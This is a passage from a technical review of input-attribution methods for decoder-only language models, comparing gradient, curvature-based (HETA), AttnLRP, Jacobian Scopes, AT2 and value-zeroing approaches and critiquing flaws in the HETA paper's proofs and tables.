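The revised paper also examines how to handle attention when a test masks a word. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights from the masked text, as it would for any new input, while fixed routing reuses the weights from the original text.

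Suppose a head attends to two words with scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the words have values of 5 and −5. The head's output is 3.8. If we set the first word's embedding to zero, its value becomes 0, and in the first layer of a model such as Llama, so does its attention score. With dynamic routing, both words then get a weight of 0.5 and the output is −2.5. With fixed routing, the second word keeps its weight of 0.12 and the output is −0.6.

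Huang and Chan use fixed routing, which holds the model's attention constant, to test whether the *content* of the chosen words matters. This separates a word's content from its effect on attention, but any real edit to a prompt changes attention too. The test also suits methods that treat attention weights as constants, including Huang and Chan's own, and it ignores influence through the query, such as that of "photosynthesis" in the question about leaves.

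In at least one case, the methods scored almost the same under fixed routing. For Mistral, all nine sets of scores, including random ones, averaged between 0.60 and 0.66 on comprehensiveness.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid masks altogether if they build a prompt in which they know what the model must have used. LongRA partly does this. Zhao and Shan kept only prompts for which the model made the same prediction with and without the irrelevant sentence, so a good explanation should include "Japan" and leave that sentence out. For the smallest GPT model, they took each method's top tokens and checked both:

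| Method | Includes the right word | Avoids the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, all layers | 94% | 71% |
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% |
| Input times gradient | 47% | 47% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |

Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines. Both Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients find the right word more often than ReAGent does, but they also pick up more irrelevant words. Input times gradient misses the right word more than half the time. These results fit the earlier account of saturation, in which a single gradient can fail and using gradients along a path helps, although the test covers only one small model. The irrelevant sentence may affect the probability of "Tokyo" without changing the top prediction, so including it isn't always a mistake.

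*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stricter test. Each prompt contains examples of an unstated rule, followed by a new case. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean either adding two letters or doubling the number. A third example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", rules out doubling, so the answer for "i" is "iii", not "ii". Only the third example settles the rule, so an attribution method should give it a high score.

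Ye and colleagues built five tasks of this kind, plus a simple one in which the prompt lists pairs such as "g → 3" and the model has to recall the value for "g". Each task had 360 questions, with 10, 50 or 100 examples in the prompt. They used six versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. To make sure the models used the deciding example, they fine-tuned them on each task and discarded questions the models still got wrong. They then added up the scores for each example's tokens. A method passed if the deciding example came first or, in a more lenient version, among the top two. With 10 examples, guessing would succeed 10% of the time, or 20% in the lenient version.

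Removal generally worked best. Ye and colleagues call this "somewhat obvious", because they designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the deciding example. More surprisingly, the plain gradient norm often beat integrated gradients and attention weights. None of the methods worked reliably across all tasks and models, and some often failed even when the task was only to recall a value from a list. Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, whereas prompting the model to identify the example that had helped worked better. Attribution did better when prompts contained many examples.

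This is the best evidence here that gradient scores can fail on decoder-only models, since it doesn't depend on broken text or on how the scores are scaled. It is weaker evidence about why they fail, because the methods didn't all have the same target. For the gradient norm, input times gradient and removal, the target was the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the answer under the rival rule. Integrated gradients had no rival answer to subtract, so it could give high scores to whatever made an answer of that general form likely. The gradient norm may have beaten integrated gradients partly because its target was more suitable.

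"vvv → vvvvv" rules out doubling on its own, but the model also has to combine it with the other examples to find a rule that fits them all. That is why the lenient version accepts second place. An additive score has to split the credit for this joint effect, and the deciding example won't necessarily get the largest share.

### Are decoders worse than encoders?

Ye and colleagues, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, Zhao and Shan, and Huang and Chan all tested attribution only on decoder-only models. Their results can show that a method does badly on a decoder, but not that it does worse there than on an encoder. That comparison is also hard to make across separate studies. On SST-2, input times gradient beat random scores both in Ali and colleagues' work on text classifiers and in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's work on Gemma. But one result is an average probability and the other is a percentage of tokens,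 so the sizes of the two advantages can't be compared directly.

Leemann and colleagues tested both BERT and GPT-2, and their weighted-average surrogate improved on a linear one by much less for GPT-2 than for BERT. This doesn't support the idea that linear explanations work especially badly for decoders, but the test compared two kinds of surrogate and didn't measure the accuracy of gradient scores.

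A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same classification task, once with a causal mask and once without, and apply the same methods and metrics to both. Any difference in the results would come from the mask. Comparing the masked network's results on classification with its results when generating longer answers would show the effect of generation.

Comparing one encoder with one decoder wouldn't be enough, because decoders differ so much from one another that a researcher could easily mistake those differences for an effect of the causal mask. Integrated gradients clearly beat random scores on GPT models but mostly failed to on OPT models of similar size. For the same Gemma architecture, deleting tokens turned at most 2.3% of sentences into unusual inputs for the fine-tuned version, but up to 81.4% for the instruction-tuned one.

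## Does adding curvature repair the scores?

In the "very good" example, where the target is b + a²b, the error in the score for "very" came entirely from the curvature term that input times gradient leaves out. An obvious repair is to add that term.

Pramanik and colleagues presented Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They argue that gradients fail on decoder-only models because a token can still matter where its gradient vanishes, and that second derivatives can detect such a token. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, makes the same argument and gives the same formula under the name HEAT. HETA combines the size of the curvature with two other quantities and uses no first derivative, rather than subtracting a curvature term from a gradient score.

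### How HETA computes a score

HETA scores every token i that comes before a target position T. It first computes a gate M(i), which estimates how much information flows from token i to T through attention. For each attention head, HETA uses a form of attention rollout to trace the attention that ends at T. It multiplies the result by the size of the token's value vector after the head's output matrix is applied, so a token that receives a lot of attention but passes on almost nothing gets a small gate. HETA then adds these products over all heads and layers and scales the totals so that the gates of all tokens sum to 1.

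The curvature term S(i) comes from the Hessian H of the target token's log-probability. With 512 tokens and 4,096 dimensions per embedding, this matrix would have about 4.4 trillion entries, far too many to store. A program can still multiply H by a chosen vector without building the matrix, by differentiating the gradient in the direction of that vector. HETA uses random vectors rₖ that contain +1 and −1 in token i's block and zeros everywhere else:

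S(i) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ ‖Πᵢ H Πᵢ rₖ‖₁,

where m is the number of random vectors, Πᵢ keeps only token i's block, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values.

For the masking term I(i), HETA hides token i and compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

I(i) = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / pᵢ(w)).

Here p is the original distribution and pᵢ is the distribution with token i masked. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The mask can be a zero embedding, an average embedding or a special token.

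The final score is

score(i) = M(i) × (β S(i) + γ I(i)),

and the main experiments set both β and γ to 0.5.

### Flat regions can also have no curvature

Pramanik and colleagues use ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with both inputs at zero to show that gradients miss influence. Both slopes are zero there, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output from 0 to 0.1. The second derivatives, which they don't calculate, are also zero because the function is constant around that point. If masking means setting an input to zero, the masking term is zero too, since both inputs are already zero. HETA would therefore give both inputs a score of zero, as the gradient does.

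In the same example, integrated gradients with a baseline of −1 for both inputs also gives zero scores. This is correct for what the method measures, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the real input, so there is no change to divide between the inputs.

Their other example is the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ), called softplus, which is nearly flat when z is very negative. At z = −10, a direct calculation gives about 0.000045 for both the slope and the curvature. Raising z from −10 to 0 raises the output by 0.69, but the slope alone predicts a rise of 0.0005, and the slope and curvature together predict 0.0027.

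The argument for curvature relies on a second-order Taylor formula that is exact for changes of any size when the Hessian is evaluated at a particular, unknown point between the original and changed inputs. HETA evaluates it at the original input instead. Curvature can differ greatly between two points. For softplus, it is 0.25 at z = 0, about 5,500 times its value at z = −10.

The example in which two words give away the same answer has this problem too. Calculating the second-order estimate for it gives:

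| Words removed | True fall in log-probability | Gradient estimate | Gradient and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Both | 2.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Adding third and higher derivatives couldn't correct the second row, because the Taylor series of log σ(z) around z = 6 converges only for steps shorter than about 6.8, and removing both words changes z by 8.

HETA's formula gives each word a curvature term of 0.04 and a masking term of 0.11. If both words have gates of ½, each scores about 0.04, roughly three quarters of it from masking. The two scores add up to 0.08, far short of the fall of 2.12, because HETA measures curvature at the flat end and masks only one word at a time.

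### Interactions and signs

The Hessian contains information about interactions in the blocks that relate one token's embedding to another's. But HETA's estimator discards those blocks, because the random vector and the part of the product it keeps both belong to the same token. An appendix instead defines a token's sensitivity as the sum of all absolute values in that token's rows of the Hessian, which would include the other tokens' columns.

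The difference matters in the "not good" example, whose target is 2g − 4gn. If g and n are one-number embeddings, the second derivative is zero within each word and −4 between them. The appendix's definition gives each word a sensitivity of 4, but the estimator gives both 0. Keeping the whole result of each Hessian-vector product, instead of one block, could recover the interaction without extra products.

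HETA also ignores the sign of the curvature. In "very good", the estimator gives "very" a curvature term of 4 and "good" a term of 0, although removing "very" lowers the target by 2 and removing "good" lowers it by 4. Because the curvature for "very" is positive, the gradient overestimates the effect of removing it. A second-order correction would therefore lower the word's score, but HETA counts the curvature as additional importance.

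The Taylor formula doesn't justify adding the absolute curvature to a score. The curvature term could still be useful if large curvature tends to accompany large influence in real models, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### What the gate and the masking term contribute

Pramanik and colleagues prove that a token with a gate of zero gets a score of zero, and describe this as a guarantee of causality. In a decoder-only model, however, the softmax gives every earlier position at least a tiny positive weight, so every token in the prompt has some route to the target. The guarantee therefore excludes only tokens that the causal mask already excludes, and the gates of the remaining tokens differ only in size.

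The gate can also reduce a correct score. Suppose masking "leaves" and masking "photosynthesis" change the prediction equally, but "photosynthesis" acts mainly by directing attention to "leaves". The gate largely reflects the content that attention copies, not what directed the attention, so "leaves" might have a gate of 0.9 and "photosynthesis" a gate of 0.1. If their curvature terms are equal, "leaves" scores nine times as high.

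Neither the gate nor the masking term depends on which token the model chose, so both would be the same whether the target was "leaves" or "roots". The masking term measures any change in the distribution, including one that makes the chosen token more likely. If a model has two options and masking a word raises the probability of the chosen one from 0.6 to 0.9, the KL divergence is 0.31. The word's HETA score is positive even though the word made the chosen token less likely.

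This independence from the chosen token may explain one of the paper's robustness results. When Pramanik and colleagues changed the sampling temperature and other decoding settings, HETA's evaluation results changed by less than 1%, while those of nine other methods changed by 2% to 5%. For a fixed prompt, decoding settings can affect a gradient only by leading the model to write a different first token, which changes the target. A good explanation often should change when the target does, but two of HETA's three parts stay the same.

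### Problems in the proofs

The paper's appendix first derives the error of a gradient estimate, ½ |Δᵀ H Δ|, where Δ is the change in the embeddings and H is again evaluated at an intermediate point. This is correct. It then claims that the error must be at least ½ μ‖Δ‖² if every eigenvalue of H has an absolute value of at least μ. (The eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions.)

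That lower bound fails when some eigenvalues are positive and others negative. For example, the Hessian of ½x² − ½y² has eigenvalues +1 and −1. The function is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its gradient at (0, 0) is also 0, so the gradient correctly predicts no change between the two points. The error is therefore 0, but under the lemma it must be at least 1. According to a remark below the proof, the error may be small in "sign-cancelling directions", which contradicts the bound. The lemma would be true if all eigenvalues had the same sign.

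According to a later theorem, HETA's error is smaller than that of gradients or masking alone, under certain assumptions. The theorem's upper bound on HETA's error is the smaller of those two errors minus positive amounts for curvature and masking. If the log-probability is exactly linear over the change and at least one token supports the answer, the gradient's error is zero and subtracting the masking amount makes the bound negative, but an absolute error can't be negative. The proof assumes that adding a positive quantity to an estimate always reduces its error, which is true only if the estimate was too low and the addition isn't too large.

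HETA also has a problem with scale. Under the theorem's criterion, scores should add up to the change in log-probability, but HETA's gates sum to 1, so it produces a weighted average of the tokens' effects. For example, if ten tokens each independently raise the log-probability by 1, and they have masking terms of 1, curvature terms of 0 and equal gates, their HETA scores add up to 0.5 instead of 10.

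The appendix also proves that some choice of β and γ is the best within HETA's own family of formulas. It calls HETA an optimal solution on this basis, but the proof doesn't compare that family with gradients or any other method.

### The reported results

A heuristic can work without a valid proof, so the experiments matter more. Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four decoder-only models: GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, Phi-3 with 14 billion, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion. They used LongRA, TellMeWhy and WikiBio, plus their own 2,000 texts that pair a story with a science passage. These are some of the results for GPT-J, where higher is better:

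| Measure | Integrated gradients | ReAGent | HETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-NC, LongRA | 1.87 | 1.68 | 10.3 |
| Soft-NS, LongRA | 0.45 | 0.37 | 2.31 |
| Deletion, LongRA | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, LongRA | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Alignment with marked evidence | −0.34 | 3.60 | 4.80 |

HETA leads in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure. Its lead on deletion is modest, and the gap between it and another method, GiLOT, which scores 0.59, is smaller than the reported variation between runs.

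HETA's lead on Soft-NC is much larger. Some Soft-NC values in the paper are negative, which suggests that they are logarithms of a ratio to random scores, as in Zhao and Shan's work. If the logarithms are natural, HETA's score of 10.3 means that its masks moved the prediction about 30,000 times as far as random masks did, compared with about 220 times for ReAGent in Zhao and Shan's tests.

As with ReAGent, differences in the scale of the scores could explain part of this. Multiplying the gate by the other terms also concentrates the scores. For example, if three tokens have gates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and their other terms are in the same proportions, multiplication raises the first token's share from 60% to 78%.

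The deletion results are also inconsistent. Two further columns measure the damage from deleting the highest-scored tokens first and from deleting the lowest-scored first. Integrated gradients gets 40.8 and 43.2, so its lowest-scored tokens apparently mattered more. The gap between the two curves should then be negative, but the paper reports it as positive, at 0.35.

### Matching numbers in the tables

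In Pramanik and colleagues' table, integrated gradients has better Soft-NC scores than ReAGent on all three benchmarks for both GPT-J and Phi-3. These results don't support their claim that ReAGent consistently ranks second.

Comparing the GPT-J results with the averages over six models that Zhao and Shan published in 2024 reveals a more serious problem:

| Row in the HETA paper | Matching row in Zhao and Shan's results | Identical values |
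|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | 5 of 6 |
| ContextCite | Input times gradient | 6 of 6 |
| Attention rollout | LIME | 6 of 6 |

The remaining value differs by 0.01. A match this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since two of the rows belong to different methods. ReAGent's results don't match. Zhao and Shan reported an average Soft-NC of 5.40 for it on LongRA, compared with 1.68 for GPT-J in the HETA paper.

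Within the HETA paper, ReAGent and three other methods also have identical results for Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 on all six measures. All 24 pairs of numbers match, although the two models differ in size and training.

The paper doesn't explain either match. Someone may have mixed up rows while preparing the tables, or reused published values without saying so. Either way, these rows can't serve as independent evidence of how badly integrated gradients, ContextCite or rollout performs on GPT-J.

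### An alignment score above its maximum

To measure alignment, Pramanik and colleagues first scale the scores of the story and the science passage so that together they add up to 1. Their measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is the total score of the marked evidence in the passage minus the total score of the whole story. HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA can't exceed 1 under this definition, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10.

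The experiments must therefore have used a different scale or formula. The program may have scaled each text's highest score to 1. The paper's heat maps highlight words with scores of at least 0.5, including "pizza", "cut" and "knife" for the target "slice". Three such scores add up to more than 1, so the heat maps can't use the stated scale either. The paper is also inconsistent about which passage tokens DSA counts. The main text refers to tokens that the model selected as important, but the appendix refers to tokens that annotators marked.

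A negative DSA isn't clear evidence of failure. The paper's photosynthesis example has 15 words of story and 13 words of science. If annotators marked two words, giving every word an equal score would produce a DSA of (2 − 15) / 28, or −0.46. Integrated gradients has a DSA between −0.28 and −0.41 on the four models. Pramanik and colleagues interpret this as an inability to isolate the relevant tokens, but they don't report a DSA for random scores.

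GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the evidence, and the researchers kept only the tokens that both models chose. Two human experts checked 200 texts and found that about 93% of the marked tokens were right and that the labels included about 88% of the tokens they should have. The labels are therefore a reasonable guide to what readers would consider evidence, but they measure how plausible an attribution is rather than how faithful it is to the model's computation.

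### Interventions inside the model

A separate experiment tests influence more directly. For 2,000 texts, Pramanik and colleagues replaced what individual tokens contributed to the vector at the target position with values from a reference run, then measured the fall in the target's log-probability. The rank correlation between the scores and these effects shows how well each method identified the influential tokens:

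| Method | GPT-J | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Scores from causal tracing | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA without the gate | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |

This appears to be the best evidence for HETA, because the measure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores or on anyone's judgement of the text. But the intervention changes information that reaches the target through incoming connections, which is close to what the gate estimates. Gradients also include longer, less direct routes, so their correlation may be lower partly because they measure something else. The experiment also can't show whether curvature helps, because it doesn't test HETA without the curvature term.

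### The cost of second derivatives

For GPT-J, the full method took 455 seconds per 1,000 texts at a stated length of 512 tokens. To save time and memory, Pramanik and colleagues approximate the Hessian with a simpler matrix of rank 64 and divide long texts into overlapping windows. At 2,048 tokens, these changes cut the time from 1,280 to 610 seconds and memory use by about a third, while the deletion score fell only from 0.60 to 0.59.

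The first of these times is surprisingly short. The masking term needs a forward pass for every token, so 1,000 texts of 512 tokens require 512,000 passes. At about two operations per parameter per token, these passes need roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or nearly three hours at the full theoretical speed of the A100 processor used in the experiments. Reusing the computation for the text before each masked token could save about half, but the curvature term would add much more.

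The texts may have been much shorter than the stated limit. Zhao and Shan's version of LongRA averages only 36 tokens per prompt. Short texts would also explain why the paper gives exactly the same times for three versions of HETA at 512 and 1,024 tokens, although they wouldn't explain why the runs at 2,048 tokens took almost three times as long. The timings are therefore a poor guide to how long HETA would take on a prompt that actually contains 512 tokens.

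For Llama 3.1, the researchers calculated curvature only in the last six layers, where the vector at a position no longer clearly represents the original word.

### Does the curvature term help?

The paper's ablations removed one part of HETA at a time and averaged the results over all four models. The table's first measure is the share of texts in which the top five tokens included some of the marked evidence after an intervention in the middle layers. The second is a deletion test on texts with an altered answer, the third is overlap with the marked evidence, and the fourth is the change in fact-checking accuracy after hiding the 60% of tokens with the lowest scores.

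| Method | Evidence in top five | Deletion with altered answer | Overlap (F1) | Fact-checking, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.81 | +3.7 |
| Without curvature | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 | +2.5 |
| Without masking | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 | +2.0 |
| Without the gate | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 | +1.6 |
| ReAGent | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.63 | +2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | +0.9 |

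Removing curvature worsens every result, but less than removing either of the other parts does. Without second derivatives, HETA still beats ReAGent and integrated gradients on all four measures. That version keeps 57% to 74% of HETA's improvement over integrated gradients, so most of the improvement can't be due to curvature.

Masking a token and measuring the change in the output is also close to what deletion tests do. The main comparison doesn't include plain removal of one token at a time, which would be a natural baseline. An ablation on GPT-J does include masking alone, which scores 2.23 on Soft-NC, compared with 3.12 for the gate alone, 2.89 for curvature alone and 9.78 for all three combined. The combined score is higher than the average of 7.8 over the same three benchmarks in the main results, possibly because the ablation used new samples.

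Pramanik and colleagues also ran one ablation that removed the gate and another that gave every token the same gate. Equal gates multiply all the scores in a text by the same number, so the two ablations should rank the tokens identically. Yet when the researchers compared token rankings between active and passive versions of sentences, the rank correlations for the two ablations were 0.68 and 0.61. This gap gives an idea of how much noise there is, so small differences elsewhere in the ablations may mean little.

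The most direct comparison of second and first derivatives replaced the curvature term with squared gradients. On GPT-J, this lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52 and the overlap with marked evidence from 0.89 to 0.81. Curvature may therefore contain useful information that squared gradients lack. But squared gradients have a different scale, which changes their weight relative to the masking term, and the comparison did not include a version with neither curvature nor squared gradients.

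## Do other methods do better on generated text?

HETA kept most of its lead without its curvature term, so adding second derivatives may not be the most useful change. Other methods change the backward pass, use a different target, learn from ablations or intervene in the model directly.

### Changing the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output, such as a token's logit, and divides it among the neurons one layer down. It repeats this until it reaches the embeddings, and at each layer the scores should still add up to the output. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to all the main computations in a transformer:

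| Computation | How AttnLRP passes a score back |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum z = Σ wᵢxᵢ | Input i gets the share wᵢxᵢ / z |
| Activation function | The input gets the whole score |
| Normalisation | Each component keeps its score |
| Product of two varying quantities | Each factor gets half |
| Softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ | Input i gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where Rᵢ is the score of output i |

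The normalisation rule has the same effect as holding the denominator constant, as Ali and colleagues did. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of their method used special rules only in the attention blocks and left out the feedforward networks' activation functions.

AttnLRP's rule for activation functions avoids the problem of zero gradients in one kind of saturation. For example, the gradients of min(3a + 2b, 4) are zero when both words are present. AttnLRP passes the output of 4 back through the cap unchanged, then divides it in proportion to 3 and 2. This gives scores of 2.4 for a and 1.6 for b, the same as integrated gradients.

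But the softmax rule still relies on a tangent. Suppose a head gives two positions attention scores of 6 and 0, so the first gets a weight of 0.9975. If that weight has a relevance of 1 and the other has none, only 6 × (1 − 0.9975) = 0.015 reaches the attention scores, and a constant term absorbs the rest. So "Photosynthesis" would still get almost no credit for directing a head to "leaves".

To test the method on Llama 2 7B, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from the highest score to the lowest, then repeated the test in the opposite order. The result is the area between the two curves, which is about zero for a useless ranking:

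| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| LRP with attention weights held constant | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP performs best on both tasks, although gradient-weighted rollout comes close on Wikipedia. In a plausibility test on Mixtral 8x7B, another decoder-only model, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was part of the marked answer for 96% of questions, compared with 68% for integrated gradients and 56% for input times gradient.

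AttnLRP takes little more compute than an ordinary gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting, expresses the method's scores as the input times a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass. AttnLRP therefore still linearises the model, but one operation at a time and with different slopes from those of the ordinary gradient.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that those slopes can depend on how a program groups its multiplications. For example, the two terms of the "very good" function, b + a²b, are 2 each when a = 1 and b = 2. If a program computes the second term as (a × a) × b, the halving rule gives "very" a total of 1 and "good" a total of 3. If it computes a × (a × b), the totals are 1.5 and 2.5. Removing a word changes the output by the same amount in both programs.

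You and colleagues also found that, on BERT, LRP matches leave-one-out results more closely than AttnLRP does if the attention weights are held constant. Most of the benefit came from the middle and later layers. AttnLRP had done better on insertion and deletion tests, so the preferred rule depends on the test. You and colleagues didn't test a decoder-only language model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a later version of LRP that works directly on the graph of operations that software builds to compute gradients, with the aim of avoiding new rules for each architecture.

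### Gradients adapted to generation

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM calculates a score at each step of generation by combining attention with a gradient. In one layer, the score of token i is

max(0, λᵢ Σ_c w_c v_ic),

where v_ic is component c of the token's value vector and λᵢ is its attention weight. The factor w_c is the derivative of the next token's logit with respect to component c of the attention output at the last position. Since that output is the sum of the weighted value vectors, the formula is input times gradient applied to the attention output instead of the embeddings, with negative scores set to zero. Grad-ELLM then adds up the scores from several layers.

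Huang and Chan also replace the softmax weights with attention scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For scores of 6, 3 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, while rescaling gives 1, 0.5 and 0. They argue that this reveals tokens with similar information to the one that gets the most attention. But it gives the middle token half the weight of the first, even though the model hardly used it. Like raw attention weights, Grad-ELLM can also credit "light" for content that came from "leaves".

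Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected comprehensiveness test for both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, compared with 0.887 and 0.517 for DeepLIFT. Without BoolQ, its average on the first model falls to 0.55, slightly behind value zeroing and last-layer attention at 0.57. It didn't come first on either of the open-ended generation tasks for either model. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that performed best for each dataset and model, which favours their method in the comparison.

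These results don't show that Grad-ELLM is more faithful than older gradient methods on generated text. It was faster than two of them, taking 0.32 seconds on one film review with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.63 for saliency and 6.45 for integrated gradients.

Jacobian Scopes, the family of methods that includes Fisher Scope, changes the target and keeps ordinary gradients. Its score for token i is

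‖vᵀJᵢ‖,

where Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to the token's embedding, and v is a chosen direction in the space of hidden states. With the output matrix's row for "leaves" as v, the score is the gradient norm of that token's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself, so it measures how strongly a token can change the state's length. A longer state spreads the logits further apart and makes the model more confident.

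Fisher Scope uses the direction that changes the next-token distribution fastest. If only two tokens are possible, this is the direction that changes the difference between their logits, so the method in effect selects the foil automatically. In the example of two words that give the same answer, both would keep a substantial score even though the answer already has a probability of 99.8%. The method still relies on a linearised network, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation, so saturation inside the network can hide a token's influence.

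Their tests used six decoder-only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One dataset, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage whose clues are spread over many sentences, and the other contains German texts with English translations. Liu and colleagues replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of token embeddings with zeros and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. These are some of the combined results, where more negative is better:

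| Method | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.39 | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| Input times gradient | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.55 | −1.17 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.41 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

The Scopes usually improve on the older methods by much less than the older methods improve on random scores. The Scopes' reported wins in 10 of 12 settings also compare the best Scope in each setting with the best older method, which favors the Scopes because there are three of them and only two older gradient methods.

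Temperature and Fisher Scope don't use the correct token, yet they often do best on a test that measures its probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on most. If so, whether a method uses a target token or the full distribution may matter less for finding important context than for separating grammar from fact.

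Input times gradient looks strong in these tests but almost useless in those of Achtibat and colleagues. The studies used different models and texts, but their metrics may also explain part of the conflict. If input times gradient finds influential tokens but often gets their sign wrong, it will rank some at the top and others at the bottom. Removing the top tokens would then do more damage than removing random ones, but removing tokens from the top down would give a similar curve to removing them from the bottom up. Neither study tests this explanation.

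AttnLRP and Jacobian Scopes both rely on derivatives, so their results are hard to reconcile with the view that gradients as such fail on decoder-only models. Even unmodified gradients can rank tokens far better than chance. The quality of the attributions seems to depend on both how the backward pass handles each operation and which output is being explained.

### Learning how much to trust each attention head

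Cohen-Wang and colleagues built AT2 to predict the effects of ablation without repeating the ablations for every reply. It gives each attention head a coefficient θ, and the score of source s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s),

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. The quantity aₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Simply averaging attention over heads gives every head the same coefficient, so a head that mostly attends to an irrelevant opening token counts as much as one that finds evidence.

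In one example, the question is how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was, and the reply mentions three distances. One head in Phi-3.5-mini attends to those three numbers in the passage, while two others attend to apparently unrelated words. AT2 learns such differences between heads from 2,000 training examples. For each example, it hides 32 random sets of tokens, one at a time, and adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate with the log odds of the original reply.

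Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 ablations for every new reply. Including training, AT2 therefore uses less total compute than ContextCite after about 2,000 replies if ContextCite runs 32 ablations per reply, or after about 250 replies if it runs 256.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and on three sets of questions with supporting texts, scoring both tokens and sentences. AT2 consistently beat the gradient's L1 norm and average attention on the top-5 drop and on the rank correlation over random ablations. It performed about as well as ContextCite-style surrogates that used a substantial number of ablations. They also attributed a reasoning model's answers to its own thoughts, with similar results. Coefficients trained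 on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

These are good results for a linear method on generated text. The comparison with gradients is narrow, though, because it included only one gradient score, the L1 norm. AT2 is also both trained and tested on random ablations, which gives it an advantage over methods that estimate something else. Its scores leave out interactions between sources, because one source's score doesn't depend on which others are present, and each head keeps the same coefficient on every prompt. The scores also refer to the reply the model originally wrote.

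On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the quality of the model's new answers. The improvement was larger than with pruning based on a surrogate fitted on 32 ablations.

### Direct intervention

Value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the result changes. Other positions can still attend to the token, but they get no content from it.

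In the earlier example of a head whose two words contribute 4 and −1, zeroing the first word's value changes the output from 3 to −1, while deleting the word changes it to −5. Value zeroing measures the effect of the word's content but not its effect on how much attention other words get.

Value zeroing doesn't use derivatives, so saturation can't hide the effect of a large change to one token, but it needs a separate computation for every token. In Huang and Chan's timings with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 45 seconds per film review, about 70 times as long as saliency. The extra computation didn't always improve the results. On the deletion test, value zeroing did better than input times gradient with film reviews but worse with BoolQ, where it scored 0.249 and input times gradient scored 0.296.

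Removing a token completely also measures its effect on attention, but can miss a fact that appears twice. Suppose a head attends equally to two words that both have a value of 4, so the output is 4. If we delete either word, the other gets all the weight and the output is still 4. Leave-one-out removal therefore gives both words a score of zero, although the output depends entirely on them. Value zeroing gives each a score of 2, because it holds the attention weights at one half.

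Value zeroing can't help if the redundancy arises after the attention step. In the example where either of two words reveals the answer, removing one lowers the log-probability by 0.12 and removing both lowers it by 2.12. If a program deleted one of them and rescored the remaining words, the other would now have an effect of 2.00. For a 500-token prompt, rescoring every remaining token before each of the first 10 deletions takes nearly 5,000 forward passes. The program would also have to delete one of the two words early, and an effect of 0.12 might not rank either near the top.

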